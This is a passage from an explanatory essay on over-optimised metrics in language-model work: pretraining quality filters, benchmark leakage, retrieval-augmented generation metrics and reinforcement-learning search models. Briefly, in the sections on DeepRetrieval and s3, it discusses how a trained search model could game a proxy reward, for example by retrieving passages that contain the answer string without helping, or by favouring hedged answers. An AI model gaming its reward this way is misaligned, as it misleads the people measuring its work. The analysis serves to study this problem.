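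### Why stricter filtering made the models worse

Gao attributes the decline to the regressional form of Goodhart's law. That can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary errors in a score normally shrink the gains from stricter selection without turning them into losses, as with rerankers.

In a second experiment, Gao trained another classifier to tell books from OpenWebText and used it to estimate how much book-like text each filter kept. The share of book-like text stayed about level until the filter discarded around 60% of pages, and then fell sharply. This suggests that the quality filter did not favour good writing in general, since the share should then have grown as junk disappeared. The share of text resembling medical abstracts declined even earlier. Both declines came before the main drop on the related task, which was LAMBADA for books and PubmedQA for medical abstracts.

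Lost variety therefore looks like a better explanation than random error. A light filter mostly removes junk, but a stricter one also removes sound text that doesn't resemble pages popular on Reddit. This is closer to extremal Goodhart, because a low score is no longer a reliable sign of junk once most of the junk is gone. The classifier also scores each page separately, so the scores don't reflect what the rest of the collection lacks. Forty gigabytes of news articles would prepare a model poorly for questions about medicine, even if every article deserved a high score.

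*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports a similar loss in another field, computer code. Models trained on web text chosen by a quality filter had the usual advantage on common-sense tasks but were worse at predicting code. Adding code selected for its variety partly made up for this.

Gao's training sets were all the same size, so a shortage of text can't explain his result. In practice, though, a stricter filter leaves less text, and the developer may have to train on the same pages repeatedly. Mohri and colleagues tested this by applying five filters to one pool of 670 million tokens and training models of different sizes for different lengths of time. Small models did better with filtered text. But models of 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered pool than with any of the filtered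 sets, even though they were tested on predicting three collections of cleaner text. Even adding documents whose words were in random order eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared near each other.

Training on the full, unfiltered crawl is not yet practical. Mohri and colleagues estimate that it would start to give better results than training on moderately strictly filtered text at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. They extrapolated this from much smaller experiments, so it could be far off. They expect filtering to remain important while computing power is limited.

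The best filter may become less strict well before that point. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, found that keeping the top 3% of text worked best at 10^20 operations and the top 30% at 10^23. Its models never had to repeat text, so larger models seem to benefit from variety even when there is plenty to train on. By contrast, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that several passes over a small, strictly filtered German collection beat one pass over a larger, less strictly filtered one. This is compatible with the results of Mohri and colleagues, whose unfiltered pool often needed several passes before it outperformed filtered text.

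### What the score selects

Gao's scores fell once filtering became strict, but in later work strict filters often raised scores. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) examined why in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, originally titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*. They trained 350-million-parameter models on text filtered with several trusted samples, and tested them on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Accuracy generally rose as the filter got stricter, though with a trusted sample of mathematical web pages it dipped at the strictest settings.

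For most of the samples, stricter filtering made these models better at predicting the trusted text only up to a point, and then made them worse, even though the filter is supposed to find more text like it. With two samples, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

The formula for the score explains how this can happen. For an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of trusted and ordinary pages,

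score = T / (T + C),

where T is how common a type of page is in the trusted sample and C is how common it is in the crawl. Suppose plain explanatory prose makes up 10% of the trusted sample and 5% of the crawl, while worked exam answers make up 1% and 0.1%. The prose scores 0.10/0.15 = 0.67 and the exam answers score 0.01/0.011 = 0.91. A filter with a cut-off of 0.9 keeps the exam answers and throws out all the prose, although prose is ten times as common in the trusted sample. The score rewards text for being unusual on the web as well as for resembling the sample.

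Nait Saada and colleagues divided one trusted sample into ten parts by classifier score. As filtering got stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring part and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The classifier had in effect filtered the trusted sample too, giving its highest scores to the part most similar to the ARC-Easy test.

This can be an advantage. In another experiment, they used a filter to build a trusted set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set was 50.1% accurate. They also used the set to build a classifier that scored the crawl, and a model trained on the top 1% was 53.8% accurate. They recommend filtering to remove bad text on a large scale, and advise against using it to pick out a tiny "golden" subset.

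Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the score measures quality more generally. When they damaged documents by shuffling the words, models trained on cleaner text mostly did better even at predicting the more damaged text. They found no such pattern when they sorted text by the classifier's score. They conclude that this kind of filtering is only "a way to better align with downstream evaluations". That seems too strong for light filtering, given their own advice about removing bad text, but it fits their results for strict filters.

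Style affects the score as well. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection, relies on a classifier trained to imitate a language model's ratings of how educational a page is. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5, and the rewriting affected two similar classifiers more. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted.

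Some of those pages may have deserved it, since a well-organised explanation can be easier to learn from than a messy one with the same facts. But a publisher who wanted to influence future models could use the same trick to get a page past the filter, which would be adversarial Goodhart.

### Better text, or text closer to the tests

The best-known strict filter comes from *DataComp-LM* (2024), or DCLM. Its classifier learned from model-written answers to instructions and from posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. DCLM tried several such training samples and chose this one by comparing the benchmark scores of the resulting models. It kept the 10% of documents that the classifier scored highest.

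*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compared this filter with a more direct approach, which keeps the web pages most similar to practice questions from ten benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy (%) of models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. All the text had first been filtered with simple rules to remove junk.

| Benchmark | No further filter | DCLM filter | Pages similar to the ten benchmarks |
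|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 54.6 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.8 | 81.4 | 82.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.7 | 50.7 | 53.3 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 94.5 | 95.9 | 96.7 |
| Average of the other six | 59.7 | 59.5 | 61.7 |
| Average of all ten | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.5 |
| Average of 39 different benchmarks | – | 46.3 | 44.2 |

The DCLM filter's whole advantage came from the four sets of exam questions. On the other six benchmarks, which include tests of common sense, trivia and word prediction, it made no difference on average. If the filter had found text that was better in general, the gains should have been more widely spread. A model that knows more science and history is still an improvement, but the overall average makes the gain look more general than it was.

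Selecting pages similar to the ten benchmarks gave the best scores on those benchmarks but lower scores than DCLM on the 39 others. The researchers call this an example of Goodhart's law. The ten benchmarks became a worse measure of general ability once the researchers selected text to match them, even though they had seemed varied enough to measure it well. Selecting for a wider range of tests reduced the problem. When the researchers chose pages similar to the 39 benchmarks, the model averaged 65.0 on the original ten, slightly above DCLM.

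Filtering could also raise scores by letting test questions into the training text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes this from optimising towards a benchmark without seeing its questions. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a French-English model, reports a test in which 35 benchmark questions and their answers were hidden among about 100,000 web documents. DCLM's classifier put every hidden question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. If a developer keeps only that 5%, any such questions already in the crawl become about 20 times as common in the training text.

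The same team found 24% of MMLU's questions in the training text of OLMo 2, a model that used DCLM's filtered data, but only 1% in its predecessor's. Some of these matches were false alarms, such as the generic question "Which of the following statements is true?" OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest, but nine other models also scored higher on them, by 3.8 to 8.5 points. The matched questions may be easier, or they may be on so many websites that every developer's training text included them.

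Leaked test material doesn't seem to be the main reason for the higher scores. In the Apple study, removing text that overlapped with the test questions lowered the average score on the ten benchmarks only from 62.5 to 62.3. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found the most overlap with MMLU and two other benchmarks in FineWeb-Edu, but the matches were shared background passages, not leaked answers. Strict filters seem to raise scores mostly by selecting text that matches the tests in subject and style.

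Gaperon's developers instead trained their classifier to identify accurate, clear and well-written text of any kind, and it did not noticeably favour benchmark questions. They report that this improved the models' writing more than their benchmark scores, which were well behind some competitors'. They had a limited budget and say that other training choices may have contributed. A team that compared filters by benchmark scores alone would probably have rejected this one, even if it wanted a model that writes well.

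## Scoring passages by whether they help the answer

More relevant passages can lead to worse answers, as some tests of rerankers showed. One remedy is to measure how much each passage helps the generator, the language model that writes the answer. A program can run the model thousands of times with different passages and compare its answers with a reference, whereas measuring this with human readers would take a new user study for every change to the system.

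Researchers have used the idea of scoring passages by whether they help the answer to build new metrics and to train models that search. In some tests, the new metrics track answer quality more closely than relevance does, but using them to choose or train a retriever has improved answers less reliably.

### Grading a passage by the answer it produces

Salemi (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, presents a method called eRAG, developed with Hamed Zamani. It gives the generator the question and one retrieved passage, grades the answer against the reference, and uses the grade as the passage's label. It then does the same for every other passage in the list:

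label of passage d = grade of the answer written from question q and d alone.

The grade can come from any measure that suits the task, such as exact match. Suppose a retriever returns five passages, and the generator answers correctly from the second or the fourth alone but not from any of the others. The labels are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the usual metrics apply to them as they would to human labels. Precision@5 is 0.4 and reciprocal rank is 0.5.

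Scoring each passage separately takes less computation than running the generator on the whole list. A language model's main computation grows with the square of the input's length, so processing 50 passages separately takes about a fiftieth as much as processing them in one prompt. The labels also identify which passages helped, which a grade for the final answer can't do.

Salemi tested eRAG with T5-small, a very small generator (60 million parameters) that received 50 passages per question. For passages retrieved by BM25, the table shows Kendall's tau between their precision, under four kinds of label, and the quality of the final answer. The task in FEVER is to judge whether a claim is true, so its answers don't appear in the text.

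| Source of the labels | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| People marked the right Wikipedia page | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| A language model (Mistral 7B) judged relevance | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| The passage contains the answer string | 0.35 | 0.40 | – |
| eRAG | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

Salemi concludes that the language model that uses the results is the best judge of the retriever. But the human labels were at a disadvantage because they applied to whole Wikipedia pages, and the test counted every passage on a marked page as relevant, including those that had nothing to do with the question.

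### Two passages that are useless apart

An employee in the Lyon office asks the staff-handbook chatbot how much parental leave she gets. One passage says that the Lyon office follows leave schedule C, and another says that schedule C gives 20 weeks of parental leave. A careful generator would respond as follows:

| Passages supplied | Response | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "Lyon follows schedule C" | Declines, because it has no number | 0 |
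| "Schedule C gives 20 weeks" | Declines, because it can't tell whether schedule C applies | 0 |
| Opening hours of the canteen | Declines | 0 |
| The two passages about schedule C | 20 weeks | 1 |

eRAG gives both necessary passages the same label as the canteen's opening hours. A retriever that found the two together would score zero, although it had supplied everything the generator needed. eRAG can also give too much credit, because it gives full marks to every copy of a useful passage, just as relevance labels do.

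Grading every combination would avoid both errors, but 20 passages form more than a million combinations. Salemi found that eRAG's correlation with answer quality fell as more passages were retrieved. Salemi gives the same reason, that each passage is labeled separately while the generator uses them together.

Oddly, eRAG's correlation in the table is highest on HotpotQA, where most questions need facts from two passages. T5-small may have been too small to combine facts often, so most of its correct answers probably came from questions that one passage could answer. If so, the blind spot should matter more with larger generators, which are better at combining facts.

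### A penalty for distractors

eRAG gives a passage that misleads the generator the same zero as one that the generator ignores. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, propose a metric that separates them, called Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG). It builds on the distracting effect, the probability that the generator answers from an irrelevant passage instead of declining. Each passage p gets a utility

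u = R × (1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)),

where R is 1 if the passage contains the information needed to answer the question and −1 if it doesn't. A relevant passage that the generator readily uses has a utility near 1, a passage that it ignores has a utility near 0, and a strong distractor has a utility near −1. For a list of k passages,

UDCG = σ( (1/k) × Σu⁺ + (γ/k) × Σu⁻ ).

Here Σu⁺ is the sum of the positive utilities and Σu⁻ is the sum of the negative ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Trappolini and colleagues set γ to 1/3, so a distractor subtracts a third as much as an equally strong relevant passage adds.

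Suppose a list has one relevant passage with a utility of 0.9 and four irrelevant ones. If each irrelevant passage has a utility of −0.1, the sum inside σ is 0.18 − 0.027 = 0.153, and UDCG is 0.54. If each has a utility of −0.9, the sum is 0.18 − 0.24 = −0.06, and UDCG is 0.49. Precision, recall and nDCG are the same for both lists if the relevant passage has the same rank. But in a test of six generators on questions from Natural Questions, replacing four weak distractors with four strong ones lowered accuracy by 5.1 to 9.1 percentage points.

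To see how well UDCG follows answer quality, Trappolini and colleagues made ten random sets of five passages for each question. They ranked the sets by result, with correct answers first, refusals next and wrong answers last, and compared this order with the order that each metric gave. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. These are the averages over six generators and five datasets:

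| Metric | Average correlation with answer quality |
|---|---|
| eRAG | 0.18 |
| nDCG | 0.54 |
| Precision | 0.58 |
| UDCG | 0.64 |

The paper reports that UDCG improves the correlation by up to 36% over traditional metrics. It also describes the 36% as an average over all generators and datasets, but in its own results the average rises from 0.54 to 0.64, which is 18%. Part of that gain comes from dropping nDCG's discount for lower ranks, since precision, which has no such discount, already reaches 0.58. A second version of UDCG, which learns a separate weight for each position in the prompt, did no better on average, so the order of five passages seems to have little effect on these generators.

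The penalty's clearer benefit is in preventing wrong answers. Trappolini and colleagues retrieved 25 passages per question and selected the best five by their labels. Selecting by utility instead of plain relevance raised the share of correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B only from 78.4% to 80.2%, but cut wrong answers from 9.5% to 3.0%. It roughly halved wrong answers from the other five generators. These results show the most that a perfect selector could achieve, because the labels depended on the reference answers, which a deployed system doesn't have.

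UDCG doesn't solve the problem of the Lyon employee. Neither passage about schedule C answers her question on its own, so UDCG counts both as irrelevant. If the generator guesses "20 weeks" from the second passage alone, UDCG even treats that passage as a distractor. Trappolini and colleagues did not test questions that need several passages. The metric also requires the generator's output probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

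### When a metric only tracks difficulty

eRAG did better than every alternative in Salemi's test and worse than every alternative in this one. Trappolini and colleagues blame its lack of a penalty for distractors and its use, in their version, of a grade based on word overlap. They also counted an answer as correct only if the prompt contained a relevant passage. This favours metrics built on the same relevance labels over eRAG, which gives credit whenever the generator gets the answer right, even from memory.

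The two tests also made different comparisons. Salemi compared scores across questions, with the retriever and generator fixed, while Trappolini and colleagues compared different passages for the same question. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, explains why this matters. A metric that gives 0.9 to every easy question and 0.2 to every hard one, whatever the retriever returns, will correlate well with answer quality because systems answer easy questions better. But it will give every retriever the same score, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

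Brabant suspects that something like this happened in a 96-question test of a telecoms company's chatbot. A retrieval metric called claim recall correlated at nearly 0.7 with people's ratings of the answers, while the share of the needed words that the retriever found correlated at only 0.35. Brabant doubts that claim recall was measuring retrieval alone, and recommends testing metrics on at least two systems. The same doubt applies to eRAG's high correlations. If the generator can answer a question without retrieval, it may answer correctly whichever passage it is given, and eRAG will then label every passage as useful.

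### Useful to which model?

Subtracting what the generator can do without help removes that error. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the utility of passage d to a language model L as

u = accuracy of L with d − accuracy of L with no passage.

They count a passage as useful if u is above zero. A passage naming the capital of France is useless to a model that already knows the capital, but may be useful to one that doesn't. A model also has to understand the passage. Zhang and colleagues found that models benefited more from passages with low perplexity, those whose wording the model could easily predict.

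They identified the useful passages for Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. Only about half of the passages that people had marked as evidence in Natural Questions and MS MARCO were useful to a given model. The table shows accuracy (%) on Natural Questions with different passages.

| Passages supplied | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 24.7 | 34.5 |
| Top 20 from the retriever | 58.1 | 58.4 | 64.1 |
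| Passages chosen by people | 70.5 | 67.3 | 73.6 |
| Passages useful to that model | 80.3 | 78.6 | 82.2 |

Each model did best with the passages selected as useful for it, second best with those chosen by people, and worst with those selected for another model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that useful passages do not transfer between models.

The size of the gap is misleading, though. Each model's passages were selected because that model had answered correctly with them, and the model was then tested on the same questions, so a high score was almost guaranteed. Passages also transfer poorly because when one model can already answer a question without them, none count as useful, and its selection omits evidence that another model needs.

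When the models picked useful passages without seeing the reference answers, all four did best with passages chosen by a stronger model rather than with their own choices. A company that replaces its generator should therefore recompute any labels based on the old one, but it probably doesn't need a separate retriever for each model. Passages that people or a strong model consider good evidence are a reasonable choice for every model.

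### Counting facts across the whole list

Scoring by nuggets, the individual facts a good answer needs, gives credit to passages that answer only part of a question. If a good report needs ten facts, a retriever can get credit for each one that appears anywhere in its results. Subtopic recall is the share of nuggets found. A related metric, α-nDCG, also reduces the credit for a nugget each time it repeats. With α at its usual value of 0.5, the second passage containing a fact gets half as much credit for it as the first, before any discount for rank.

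Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, tested whether such scores predict how many nuggets end up in the finished answer. They paired each of five retrievers with one of two rerankers or none, which gave 15 set-ups, and ran them with four programs that write reports. The simplest program searches once. Two others write several queries of their own, and the most complex, built with LangGraph, keeps searching to fill gaps it finds in its evidence. The table shows Pearson correlations across the 15 set-ups, averaged over 19 report topics. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

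| Report writer | nDCG with nugget labels | α-nDCG | nDCG with relevance labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Three queries | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Ten queries | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Repeated searches (LangGraph) | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The retrieval score predicted report quality less well when the report writer did more of its own searching. A program that notices a gap and tries another query can partly make up for a poor retriever, but it may then be limited by how well it writes queries. The extra searching did not consistently improve the reports, and LangGraph often covered fewer nuggets than the program with ten fixed queries.

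Samuel and colleagues conclude that nugget-based scores are reliable predictors and that they predict better than relevance does. The second claim holds mainly for individual topics. For the simplest report writer, the correlation across all topics and set-ups was 0.56 for α-nDCG and 0.14 for relevance. But these figures mix differences between retrievers with differences in difficulty between topics, which is the problem Brabant describes. The averages in the table matter more for choosing a retriever, and in those averages relevance did about as well as nuggets for three of the four programs. On a second benchmark, with 55 shorter questions, relevance matched α-nDCG or did slightly better.

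Weak retrievers also account for much of the strongest correlation, 0.88. It falls to about 0.25 when recalculated from the published scores without the four set-ups with the lowest retrieval scores. Clarke and Dietz made the same objection to high agreement between human and machine judges. A team can use nugget scores to distinguish a bad retriever from a good one, but the scores are much less useful for choosing between two good ones.

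The researchers also scored passages and reports against the same nuggets, which makes some agreement between the two scores likely. In a test on video, set-ups with better retrieval scores produced reports that covered slightly less, with correlations between −0.54 and −0.68. Samuel and colleagues think the model was relying on information about the events from its training, since better retrieval made the reports more accurate.

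### From a better score to better decisions

A correlation doesn't establish that acting on the score will improve answers. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee, 2026) tested several decisions separately. It used a score called answer support, for which GPT-4.1 grades from 0 to 3 how much the claims in a passage contribute to answering the question. A grade of 2 or 3 counts as support.

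They first applied it to five test collections, keeping a human relevance label only if the passage also had answer support. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, only 19% of the labels remained. Scoring with the remaining labels changed the ranking of the 10 or 11 retrieval systems on every collection and changed the top system on four of the five.

Removing labels at random can also reorder systems, so Ghosh and colleagues compared their result with 100,000 random removals of the same size. TREC-COVID, a collection about the coronavirus, was the only one of the five collections where filtering by answer support changed the order more than random removal usually did. Random removals changed it as much only 2.4% of the time. With five collections, there is about a 12% chance that at least one would produce such a low figure by luck. But the change also has a plausible cause, since passages without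 answer support had supplied 47.5% of one retriever's score and only 13.6% of another's.

Next, they used answer support to train a reranker, dividing the wrong passages in the training data into those with no evidence and those with partial evidence. On three collections, its nDCG@10 was 0.0027, 0.0021 and 0.0072 higher than that of a version that ignored this distinction. All three 95% confidence intervals included zero, so the data are compatible with no improvement. The interval for the largest gain ran from −0.0026 to +0.0185. The test was fairly narrow, because the two versions differed only in which wrong passages they learned from.

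The remaining tests used TREC's 2025 RAG track, with 11 retrieval systems and 18 topics. Ghosh and colleagues used some of the topics to choose the best retriever, once by relevance and once by answer support, then compared the answers on the other topics. Gemma 3 27B wrote the answers under a standard prompt to answer as fully as the passages allowed, and again under a prompt that also encouraged it to cover more distinct facts. In a separate test, the researchers kept the retriever the same and replaced passages that lacked answer support with lower-ranked ones that had it. As a control, they made a similar number of replacements at random.

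Two language models, Qwen3-30B and Claude Sonnet 5, judged what share of the vital nuggets each answer fully covered. An effect of +0.05 is a gain of five percentage points.

| Use of answer support | Judge | Effect on answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a retriever, standard prompt | Qwen | −0.0065 | −0.0617 to +0.0497 |
| Choosing a retriever, standard prompt | Claude | +0.0018 | −0.0235 to +0.0260 |
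| Choosing a retriever, coverage prompt | Qwen | +0.0583 | +0.0202 to +0.1069 |
| Choosing a retriever, coverage prompt | Claude | +0.0324 | +0.0072 to +0.0588 |
| Filtering the passages | Qwen | +0.0289 | +0.0051 to +0.0518 |
| Filtering the passages | Claude | −0.0003 | −0.0162 to +0.0173 |

Choosing a retriever by answer support helped with one prompt and made no clear difference with the other. This is plausible, since a generator that tries to cover more facts should gain more from passages that contain them. But 18 topics are too few to be sure. Under the standard prompt, Qwen's interval runs from a loss of six points to a gain of five, so the experiment could have missed a worthwhile improvement. The intervals for the two prompts also overlap, and chance may account for part of the difference.

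Filtering improved scores when Qwen was the judge but not when Claude was, though a true gain of about one percentage point would fall inside both intervals. But on individual topics, the two judges, grading the same answers, agreed on whether filtering had helped or hurt in only 8 of 18 cases, a disagreement that a team with only one judge would have missed.

Filtering may also have changed the evidence too little to have much effect. Two people checked samples of 15 passages without knowing which ones the filter had kept. Both found useful evidence in 14 of the 15 that the filter kept and the random control dropped. But they also found it in most of the passages that the filter dropped, 11 or 12 of 15. Ghosh and colleagues take this as confirmation that filtering improved the evidence, but a difference of two or three passages is weak support.

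Finally, they tried to predict answer quality on a topic from the retrieval scores, using a formula fitted to the other 17 topics. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the overall average. All 60 linear models had a negative R², whether they used relevance, answer support or both. With the main prompt and Qwen as judge, R² was −0.073 for relevance and −0.080 for answer support.

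All 60 models used the same 18 topics, so their failures are not independent. A slightly negative R² is also normal here. Ignoring retrieval and guessing the average of the other 17 topics would produce one too, because leaving out a topic with good answers lowers the guess for it. So the scores had no detectable predictive value, but they weren't misleading.

These results are more compatible with those of Samuel and colleagues than their conclusions suggest. Retrievers with much higher scores tend to produce better answers, but smaller score differences among 11 competitive systems do little to predict answer quality on an unfamiliar topic.

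### Training a search model on the outcome

The hardest test of a score is to use it as a training target. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that earned high rewards. Two 2025 projects led by Pengcheng Jiang at the University of Illinois trained search models this way, one rewarding retrieval and the other rewarding the final answer.

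Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepRetrieval*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite users' queries. The reward was a retrieval score that depended on the task, and for searches of medical literature it was recall within the first 3,000 results. On PubMed, a database of medical papers, recall reached 65.1%, compared with 24.7% for the best earlier method. Recall is probably a good measure of usefulness here, because someone reviewing all the evidence on a treatment needs to find nearly every study.

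For question answering, the reward depended on how high the first passage containing the answer string ranked. On Natural Questions, top-20 accuracy rose from 63.0% to 72.7%. This reward is easier to earn with passages that don't help answer the question. A model that has memorized Abraham Lincoln's date of birth can put "February 12, 1809" in the query. A passage about Charles Darwin, who was born on the same day, then becomes more likely to appear and counts as a hit.

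Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, took the reward from the answer instead. Their search model, with 7 billion parameters, writes a query, selects useful passages from the results, and decides whether to search again. A separate generator, which training leaves unchanged, then writes the answer. The reward is called Gain Beyond RAG:

reward = accuracy with the selected passages − accuracy with the top passages from an ordinary search.

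s3 gets a reward of 1 when the passages it selects lead to a right answer and ordinary search leads to a wrong one. It learned from 2,400 questions, compared with 70,000 for DeepRetrieval.

The s3 paper compares the two systems on six question-answering datasets, with Claude 3 Haiku writing the answers. s3 averaged 58.9% and DeepRetrieval 52.3%, which looks like a clear win for the answer-based reward. But the two used different retrievers, and s3's was better to begin with:

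| System | Retriever | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRetrieval | BM25 | 44.1 | 52.3 | 8.2 |
| s3 | E5, an embedding model | 51.1 | 58.9 | 7.8 |

DeepRetrieval gained slightly more than s3 when each is measured from its own starting point, although on five medical datasets s3 gained 3.2 points and DeepRetrieval 2.7. These results show that training on a retrieval score improved answers substantially. They don't show which reward is better, because a weak retriever leaves more room for improvement and the systems also differ in size and in how often they search.

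Search-R1 is a fairer comparison for s3 because it used the same retriever. A single model searches and answers, and it was rewarded for exact matches on its own answers. Haiku averaged 57.8% when it answered from passages found by the 7-billion-parameter version, which was trained on 170,000 questions. That was about a point lower than with s3. With passages from the 3-billion-parameter version, Haiku averaged only 46.1%, which was worse than with ordinary search, so rewarding a model for its own answers doesn't guarantee that it will find passages that help another generator.

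### The new reward as a target

Gain Beyond RAG measures usefulness more closely than top-K accuracy does, but it is still a proxy. It counts an answer as correct if the reference answer appears in it, or if a language model labels it as containing the reference answer. An answer that lists three possible dates would pass if one of them was right. The generator can't learn to write such answers, because training doesn't change it, but the search model could learn to select passages that make them more likely. The researchers had already found one such weakness, that the answer "not true" contains the string "true", so they removed yes-or-no questions from the training data.

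A second risk is that the search model learns the quirks of one generator, but the results are reassuring. The researchers used Qwen2.5 14B to choose the training questions, and s3 raised its accuracy by 7.0 points over ordinary search, compared with 7.6 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 7.8 for Claude 3 Haiku. If s3 had mainly learned what suits one model, the other two should have gained less.

Exact-match scores improved less consistently. With Qwen2.5 7B, they rose from 13.9% to 17.7%, but with Haiku they fell from 10.4% to 10.2% while the more lenient measure rose by nearly eight points. This is probably because Haiku tends to write full sentences, which fail exact match even when they are right. Still, the size of the improvement depends heavily on the same kind of grading that supplied the reward.

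The s3 reward formula can give −1 when the selected passages spoil an answer that ordinary search would have got right. But the researchers trained only on questions that ordinary search got wrong, to concentrate on the hard ones. For those questions, the reward can only be 0 or 1, so the search model was never penalized for adding a distractor to a question that was already easy.

It also gets no reward when the generator correctly declines to answer a question that the collection doesn't cover. A search model trained only on questions with known answers is not rewarded for stopping when there is nothing to find, and each further search may bring in another passage that leads the generator to guess.

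More recently, researchers have tried to reward more than a correct answer. Liu and colleagues trained RubricRanker with written criteria for a whole set of documents. In *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) score a set of passages on nine qualities, including whether the passages complement each other and whether a model could reach the answer from them alone. This scoring could give full credit to the two passages about schedule C. Across the rerankers in the study, the average score had a correlation of 0.92 with answer quality.

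They then turned the scoring criteria into a method for selecting passages, called Rubric4Setwise, and report that it led to the best answers in their tests. Language models write the criteria after being given the reference answer, and each criterion must mention specific facts from the question and answer. As they formulate it, the method selects passages using those same criteria, which gives it much the same advantage as the report writer Crucible had when it received the assessors' nuggets. A deployed system would have to write its criteria without the reference answer, and would probably gain less.

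## Testing and protecting a metric that is being optimised

A team can over-optimise even a score based on usefulness, such as eRAG or Gain Beyond RAG. The team can test a metric before relying on it and take precautions while tuning against it, but researchers disagree about how much these steps can achieve.

### Can the gap be closed?

Zobel (2022), in *When Measurement Misleads*, argues that the gap between scores and human satisfaction can't be closed in batch experiments, which score a system on stored queries and relevance judgements, with no users present. In his view, such scores leave out part of what people do and want, however good the labels and the formula are. He draws on Goodhart's law and on the Lucas critique from economics, which holds that patterns in past data may not survive a new policy because people respond to it. *The Limits of Batch Assessment of Retrieval Systems*,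 a review from the British specialist group BCS IRSG, quotes his closing advice, including that anyone who optimises for a particular measure should verify the results "independently of the measure".

In their 2026 paper on validity, Thomas and colleagues call Zobel's claim a reasonable hypothesis, but say it leaves open how large the gap is and how small it would need to be. They distinguish apparent effectiveness, the score a system receives in an evaluation, from actual effectiveness, how well the system does what its designers want. An evaluation is valid to the extent that the two agree.

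Suppose a language model judges 96% of a staff-handbook chatbot's answers correct, while the employees who asked the questions find only 80% correct. Tuning the chatbot further can raise the judge's figure by at most four percentage points and may not help the employees. The team would gain more from improving the judge, because a better one would catch the wrong answers that the current one accepts.

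The two sides are closer than they sound. Thomas and colleagues accept that some gap will always remain, since even the person who asked a question doesn't judge results with perfect consistency. In one study they cite, judges who saw two nearly identical documents for the same need agreed with themselves only 76% to 85% of the time. Zobel's claim is also about batch experiments, whereas Thomas and colleagues measure the gap by going back to real searchers. Their reply is more useful in practice, because anyone choosing a metric will want to know whether it is off by two points or twenty. But the gap may widen once a team starts to optimise the metric, so measuring it once isn't enough.

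### Six principles

Thomas and colleagues set out six principles for checking an evaluation. For the handbook chatbot, they would work roughly like this:

1. Define the target. "Useful" might mean that the employee learns her correct entitlement, or that she no longer needs to ask the personnel department. Thomas and colleagues suggest starting with examples of bad answers, which are often easier to describe than good ones.
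2. Check that the score moves as theory predicts. One proposed rule is that adding results to the end of a ranking should never make it worse. That suits a person who can stop reading, but not a generator that processes every passage and may be misled by the last one.
3. Check reliability by repeating the evaluation on the same data and on different samples of questions. At Bing, the results of A/B tests differed by 20% depending on whether analysts averaged over interactions, sessions or people.
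4. Compare the score with other measures of the same thing. Agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because two measures can share a fault.
5. Check that the score predicts the outcome, using "gold" labels from people who had the question, or results that the team has deliberately made worse.
6. Read individual cases. Thomas and colleagues describe a study by Alaofi and others in which language models looked like reasonable relevance judges overall. Only close reading showed that simple keyword matches were fooling them.

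Teams probably skip the first principle more often than the others. If nobody has decided whether a correct refusal counts as a useful answer, statistics cannot show whether the metric scores refusals correctly.

### Making results worse on purpose

Thomas and colleagues use the term "controlled degradation" for deliberately making results worse. This gives a team pairs of results where it already knows which is better, without recruiting searchers.

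For example, take a question with one relevant passage, which the retriever has ranked first of five. The team makes three changes to the list, one at a time, and recomputes two metrics:

| Change to the five passages | Top-5 accuracy | nDCG@5 | Likely effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | – |
| Replace the relevant passage with the canteen's opening hours | 0 | 0 | Much worse |
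| Replace the other four passages with strong distractors | 1 | 1 | Somewhat worse |
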